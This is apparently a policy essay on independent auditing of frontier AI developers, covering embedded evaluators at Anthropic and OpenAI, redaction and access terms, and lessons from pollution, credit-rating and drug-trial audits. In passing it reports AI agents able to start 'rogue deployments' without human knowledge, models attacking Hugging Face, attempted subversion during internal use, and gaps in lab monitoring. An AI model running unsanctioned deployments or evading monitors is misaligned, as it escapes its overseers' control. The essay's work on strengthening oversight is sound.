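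Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more difficult problem. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it sells a security product built on Claude. Earlier in 2026, Accenture expected its business with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

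If Faculty's evaluators discovered that Claude often ignores its instructions when it works unattended, a blunt public report would hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's, because Accenture's consultants are recommending the model to their clients. Pooled funding wouldn't change this, since Accenture would still have those sales even if a government paid for the whole evaluation. The arrangement also appears to fail the researchers' condition about other significant business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

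There are also reasons to expect useful work from Accenture. Anthropic chose it partly because it knows how businesses use AI in practice, which a small nonprofit may not. Accenture's clients would suffer if Claude failed, and they might not forgive Accenture if it had known about the flaw. Accenture also works with OpenAI, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone. These are good reasons to let Faculty look for flaws, but they don't make Faculty a good choice to tell the public whether Anthropic is keeping its promises.

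Anthropic seems to have recognized some of this problem. In October it set out four requirements for embedded evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists them as expertise, real independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Independence means having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. An evaluator that Anthropic pays directly doesn't easily meet that requirement.

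Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward for a similar reason. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches, and considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was over four times Goodfire's valuation in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was much smaller, at $1 million.

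The main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, the work may still make OpenAI's models safer, since a hidden problem in a training run is worth finding whoever reads about it first, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

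### METR's money and METR's access

METR is much better funded than most evaluators. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The free computing it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of that sum, so METR could probably have paid for it. But money could not have replaced the invitation METR needed to enter OpenAI's offices.

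METR has acknowledged this pressure and says the free computing adds to it. It has also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI lab staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

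Strict rules against personal ties would leave very few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances a person's skills against potential bias. That compromise is reasonable when an evaluator has a friend at the company under review, but less so when the evaluator's spouse owns a lot of its stock.

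Publication terms can vary widely even for one evaluator. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Lawyers and security staff can identify trade secrets, so giving communications staff a veto suggests that OpenAI was also worried about how the results would look. The month before, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing any company's approval.

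### How a redaction summary statement works

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments but did not ask their permission to publish.

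Readers of a redacted report can't see what the company removed, so METR added a redaction summary statement on whether anything important was missing. Suppose a company removes ten passages. If METR thinks none of them matters much to its conclusions, it writes that nothing important is missing. But if one passage shows that the company's monitoring often fails, METR qualifies the statement, so readers know that important evidence was removed but not what it was.

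If a company redacts something important, METR will usually issue a qualified statement, which may worry readers more than the original passage would have. This makes it harder for a company to make an alarming report reassuring by removing the evidence. But METR decides what counts as important, and it said it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not tell readers where, because it didn't think the details changed its conclusions about risk.

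METR also let companies leave the exercise, without any public announcement, at any time before they approved the disclosures. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers would never have known it had taken part. METR could have prevented this by publishing the list of participants at the start, but fewer companies might then have joined. It said its need for good relationships with the companies influenced this choice. For the same reason, it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

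Dropping a claim that can't be defended is good practice. The public loses more when evaluators avoid comparing companies, because a company that looks worse than its rivals has a strong reason to improve. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. A customer or regulator would want to know at which company this was most likely to happen.

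Anthropic's October agreement with METR goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work.

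Anthropic did not offer these terms to everyone. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

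An opinion column in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide disputed redactions. The company could still correct errors and point out dangerous details, but it would no longer decide what to remove. METR's right to complain is a weaker safeguard, because readers who learn of a dispute can't tell which side is right.

### Four days with Astra

An evaluator who is free to publish may still not have enough time to find anything. Several evaluation organizations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for their work. It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, as well as guidance that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

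SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, used the AEF-1 standard to describe its pre-release assessment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment and got only four days, a fifth of what the standard says is often necessary.

Giving evaluators less time could make them much less likely to find a flaw. If testers have a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw on any given day, they have about a 19% chance of finding it in four days and a 64% chance in 20. The real difference may be larger, since evaluators often spend the first days setting up their tests. If testers missed the flaw because they had only four days, OpenAI could still truthfully report that independent experts had tested the model and not found it.

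SecureBio's disclosure lets readers discount the results, which is the main benefit of the AEF-1 standard. But the standard can't make a developer give evaluators more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

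If SecureBio had refused to work on such terms, Astra would probably have been released on the same date with one fewer test of its biological abilities. Refusing would help only if most good evaluators did it together, or if customers or officials treated a missing evaluation as a reason for concern. A nonprofit that is worried about biological weapons will therefore be tempted to accept almost any terms.

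### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16. The company said assessors would have some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. It linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly satisfies them. He points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge, which the agreements clearly don't fulfill.

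Altman had promised access like an employee's, but the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages or talk freely to employees. Amodei, whose example Altman said he would follow, had called for ongoing access, but Apollo will stay for four months and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was one of the main jobs Amodei had in mind.

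METR's assignment is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose what to look for within that run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

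Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She considers such conversations important because "they tell you what you're missing." Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

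Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's six evaluators can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

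Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could ask for the logs, and if they showed the gap, it could publish the finding. If it couldn't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

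This rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip or employees' mistakes. It also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm awkward facts, because a published refusal would look suspicious. But an engineer who wasn't on the approved list, and who might be the only person who knew that the monitor was off, would know that OpenAI would hear about the conversation before it properly began.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These categories are sensible, but intellectual property is broad and could cover much of what an evaluator needs. Reuters notes that information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be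 relevant to a model's risks.

Apollo's limited scope restricts what it can prove. One of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would disprove this. But Apollo can examine only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to, so finding no example would provide little evidence about the rest. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion.

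OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is providing deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. Caution about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator may work for several rivals at once, and attackers have already stolen a key from METR.

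Starting small makes sense when neither side has done this before. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate who also criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but thinks all four collaborations are reasonable as a first step. Security explains the narrow scope less well. If OpenAI trusts METR with saved versions of a model from its largest training run, it is hard to see why letting METR also check whether staff had followed the company's safety rules would add much risk. Anthropic also risks leaks, yet it has given METR far broader access.

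### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October, about a month before the agreements, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also been involved in investigating the attack.

OpenAI said the three fired employees had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

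The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. METR declined to comment.

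In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but Mowshowitz observes that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

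The public evidence isn't enough to determine why OpenAI fired the three employees. All three had recently voiced alarm about AI or criticized OpenAI in public, so the company may have had a motive to retaliate. But they may have mishandled information, and companies often have legal reasons not to explain a dismissal. Three cases are also too few to show how OpenAI treats safety staff in general.

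Both accounts suggest that contact with an outside evaluator played a part in the firings. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, but did not say that the contact had been acceptable. Whichever side is right, an employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a faulty monitor knows that OpenAI fired the person who was the technical contact for an embarrassing investigation. The employee can't tell from OpenAI's public statements what he did wrong, so it is safer to say nothing. The three fired employees say their firings have had a chilling effect on former colleagues, which is plausible, but they have an interest in the dispute and nobody has measured the effect.

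November's approved lists could make this better or worse. An approved employee has OpenAI's permission to talk to Apollo, which is more protection than Korbak appears to have had, but for everyone else the list is a warning not to talk. All three former employees consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it.

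Apollo's two reports could provide some of the missing evidence, since Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its work. It could publish how many employees it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved, and how often OpenAI declined to confirm what they said. The list would look like a security measure if OpenAI approved almost every request, but many refusals would suggest that OpenAI was using it to control what evaluators heard. These figures would not show how many employees had something to say but decided that speaking was too risky.

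## What would make a paid auditor honest?

OpenAI decides which evaluators to invite back, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Companies in older industries also choose and pay their auditors, and researchers have measured how this affects what the auditors report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

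The system had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Its teams had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

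*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories in the new system, assigned each of those factories an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

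Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates in smoke, while rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks were. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one in that range, because it would show compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

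The factories then polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did more than attract better auditors.

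The researchers tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed, but the accuracy bonus and the rechecks both seem to have helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors at old-system factories became more accurate after they learned that someone might recheck their work there too. The three-year limit and the threat of losing certification were already in force, so those safeguards were not enough by themselves.

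The changes also support each other. A factory can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings. Even with some rechecks, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work if factories choose whom to hire. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now picks the auditor so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed fee.

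An AI auditor's job is less clear, because no instrument can check whether a developer's catastrophic risk is "low", whereas particulates have a legal limit and a second engineer can measure them again. Much of the evidence behind such a rating is easier to recheck. A second auditor could check whether a monitor ran throughout May, whether a published test score is reproducible, or whether staff followed the company's release rules. AI even has an advantage here, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second auditor, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

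Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas few organizations can examine an advanced AI model in depth. Random assignment could still help with a small pool. If only three auditors were qualified, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favorite, but it couldn't promise that auditor next year's work in return for a lenient report. Random assignment would also help with unpaid evaluators like METR.

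The harder difference is that Gujarat's regulator acted on violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories. If an honest AI audit has no such consequences, the developer may read about a serious problem and not fix it.

### When borrowers started paying for their ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In July 1974, it started charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

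*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

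The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest (in 1974 dollars). S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating can still be accurate. A company that pays an agency may also tell it more, and agencies that switched to charging issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. An AI developer might similarly be more open with an auditor it has hired. Payment can therefore give an auditor more information but also bias it in the developer's favor, and a good system would try to preserve the openness while preventing the bias.

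Credit ratings also contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave top ratings to bundles of bad loans. Research described in the Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about the kinds of debt that earned them the most. In 2005, complex products such as these bundles brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds.

Auditors paid by AI developers would probably favor their clients, as the bond evidence suggests, but nobody can say by how much. An auditor with only a few possible clients may be more afraid of losing one than S&P was, but some AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff care more about safety than fees. Nobody could see a bias of a fifth of a category in a single report. Jiang and his coauthors could detect one that size in bond ratings only because two agencies rated the same bonds and changed their payment models at different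 times.

Investors can eventually check a bond rating against whether the borrower repaid. But if a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, an auditor who wrongly calls that risk negligible will still look right 99 times out of 100.

### Drug trials paid for by drug companies

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for many of the studies that test them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with independent ones. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

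More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials funded by industry and others.

Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But they also found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

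This is a warning for AI, because a study can pass a checklist of good methods and still favor whoever paid for it. The choice of comparison could be one cause. A drug company might test its product against a weak rival, and an AI developer rating a jailbreak can choose which other models to compare with its own. The mismatch between results and conclusions also suggests that readers should check an evaluation's summary against its numbers. But drug companies often run their trials themselves, so the effect could be smaller for an outside auditor who designs the tests.

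### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how such audits could work. The auditor would check whether a developer's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

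The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harm caused by a model, theft of or tampering with models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and his coauthors want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who examines only one product could assess it correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. For example, an auditor might find strong safeguards on a company's public chatbot while the company is also running a research model with weaker safeguards and access to its internal network. The models that attacked Hugging Face came from this less visible part of OpenAI's work, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have found the problem.

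The company might also loosen the chatbot's filters a week after the audit, or connect it to tools that make a harmless model dangerous. It might protect the chatbot well but leave the servers that store its models exposed. An auditor therefore needs to examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Records of computing use are valuable because they would reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned.

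Auditors would specify what would make their conclusions expire. For example, if an auditor approved a model with a certain filter switched on, the approval would lapse when the company switched the filter off. Things that change slowly, such as the company's safety culture, might need a thorough check only once or twice a year.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers who learn that "independent experts found no serious problem" need to know how hard the experts looked. Brundage and his coauthors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

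| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, a few internal documents and the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
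| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of training logs, and staff from several departments | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
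| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-1 was already possible in January 2026, and the group expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year. It thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. It recommends AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones.

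In 2025, Anthropic told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on Claude Opus 4's written reasoning, a claim that turned out to be doubtful. An auditor at the first level, AAL-1, takes such statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would have samples of the training logs and be expected to rely mainly on direct evidence. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, less than even a typical AAL-1 audit takes.

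Auditors know more at higher levels, but even an auditor who knows everything can write a lenient report. The proposal partly addresses this by tightening the independence rules at each level. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This leaves a gap, because the developer may still pay at the two levels available first.

Ten AAL-2 audits might cost $10 million or a little more, which the leading developers could easily afford between them, so cost doesn't justify the gap. The difficulty is finding someone with the authority to collect the money and assign the auditors.

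### What independence would require

Brundage and his coauthors would bar payments that depend on an audit's result. A lead auditor couldn't own shares in the company, and people moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit of their former or future employer. Auditors would publish their financial ties and keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, which would be hard for a consulting firm like Accenture.

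They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the limit. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each and exceed that limit. The group acknowledges this problem and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work.

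Expertise is scarce too. The group estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of advanced AI at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The group suggests letting these experts do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests and work under a lead auditor who has no shares.

Rotation, which makes a company change auditors every few years, can stop an auditor from becoming too friendly with a client or defending its own past mistakes. But if the company chooses the replacement, every candidate still has a reason to seem accommodating. Rotation would also be expensive in such a small field. A new auditor might spend months learning how a developer's systems work, and would be less likely to notice when the developer's answers contradict last year's. When Congress reformed American accounting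 in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it.

The same reform created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and his coauthors want a similar body for AI. It could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did bad work, and it could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be expected to count the refusal against the developer, which would make it riskier to conceal a bad result by claiming secrecy.

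The group called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

### Licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, proposes a market of independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organizations to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers would volunteer for these checks in return for a trusted certificate and "legal clarity".

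For example, the government might require that a model give a beginner no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. One independent verification organization (IVO) might test this with human volunteers and another with automated questions. If developers could choose between them, each IVO would have a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests. An IVO that certified dangerous models could lose its license.

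Freedman argues that specialist organizations could establish the technical facts, while elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. His reasons are that officials often lack the expertise to test the latest models and can't change rules quickly enough, and that developers have too much interest in the result.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023. According to Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the private regulators in that system could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's version, an IVO's only serious penalty would be to refuse certification, and it would lose a paying customer by doing so.

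Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it could also give them less reason to be careful. In the earlier example of a $500 million flaw, a certificate that reduced the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 2% would lead the developer to stop looking for the flaw, and the public would depend on the IVO to find it.

Brundage and his coauthors warn that offering broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented.

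California enacted a version of this idea on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved IVOs, and AB 1405 requires other AI auditors to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws don't require any developer to get an audit, but an audit can help reduce a developer's liability. From 2029, auditors may not check their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit.

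According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside leading AI companies.

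California's restrictions on auditors' ties are useful, but the rules meant to keep auditors independent in Gujarat's original system did little good while factories could choose and pay their own auditors.

### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks developers would prefer IVOs that were quick, cheap and undemanding, so the successful ones would do the minimum the government allowed. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008. If an agency employee thought a bundle of loans didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency.

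Customers might not correct this. Someone buying a house wants strict fire codes because they could die in a fire. But a company buying an AI model bears only part of the harm the model might do, so it may prefer a model whose developer spent more on features and less on safety checks.

The threat of losing a license deters lenient reports only if they are likely to be discovered. Suppose an IVO's license is worth $10 million in future profits, and a lenient report would bring it an extra $500,000. If the chance of losing the license is 2%, the expected cost of leniency is $200,000, which is less than the gain. If rechecks raised the chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $2 million, and an honest report would be more profitable.

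The threat of losing a license can keep an auditor honest only if the government is willing to revoke it. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. If only a handful of AI auditors are qualified, officials might be even more reluctant. A partial penalty, such as a fine or a year with fewer assignments, would probably be a more credible threat than closing the auditor.

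Random assignment would deal with the problem more directly, since developers couldn't reward lenient IVOs by choosing them. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their tests, which is true if every IVO gets the same amount of work regardless of quality. But Gujarat assigned auditors at random and still paid the accurate ones more. A public body could likewise give more assignments to IVOs whose findings held up when someone else repeated the tests. IVOs would then compete on accuracy, at least for findings that a second team can check.

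This would work badly if participation stayed voluntary. A developer could decline to join, or could leave after being assigned a strict IVO and wait for a more lenient one. A compulsory audit, like the one Illinois has enacted, would prevent this, but the conflict remains if the developer can still choose the auditor.

Freedman is right that government may not have the staff to do all of this testing itself. Scholl's objection is much stronger against an IVO that developers choose than against private verification in general. But neither random assignment nor rechecking addresses Scholl's other complaint, that technical facts will be politicized. He notes that vaccines have come under political attack despite the evidence that they are safe.

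Another possible answer is to make auditors pay for their mistakes. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of $745,000, which Scholl considers trivial. A larger penalty might make an AI auditor more careful, but an auditor that earns $1 million can't cover billions of dollars in damage. It might also refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which most need an audit.

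Auditors may also fear that a developer will sue them over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and his coauthors support limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practices, as long as victims can still recover damages from the auditor or the developer. A sensible rule would protect an auditor who made an honest mistake but not one who falsely claimed to have run a test.

### Letting insurers hire the auditor

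An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to want an honest audit. Suppose it sells a developer a policy that pays up to $100 million, and a $1 million audit would reduce the chance of a full claim from 3% to 1%. The audit would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $2 million, twice its price, so the insurer has a good reason to buy it and to avoid an auditor that overlooks problems.

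Brundage and his coauthors call insurers natural buyers of audits for this reason. Businesses that use AI could add to the pressure if insurance were cheaper for those using audited models. But some insurers have started excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, and others haven't made clear whether they cover it. Brundage's group wants governments to quickly settle pending requests for such exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to have explicit coverage.

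Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The average loss to society is $5 million, but the insurer with the $100 million policy loses only $10,000 on average, so it has almost no reason to pay for an audit that would find this danger. The group itself expects insurance to be most useful for everyday risks from using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

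Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors tend to favor those investors' positions, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. An insurer might similarly welcome an unfavorable audit that justified a higher premium. If it was competing hard for a developer's business, it might prefer a quick audit that let it offer a lower premium. An insurer would still usually be a better client than the developer, but the auditor would also need protection from the insurer's interests.

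### Who gains from more audits?

Many supporters of auditing would benefit from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has coauthors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work, and two from the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance for AI. The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't mean that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

AVERI has an interest too, since compulsory audits would make an institute that specializes in them more influential. Its first recommendation is that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for research into the quality of audits and auditors, and AVERI could be a natural recipient of that money. If much of it came from AI companies, the people judging the auditors would depend on the same companies as the auditors do.

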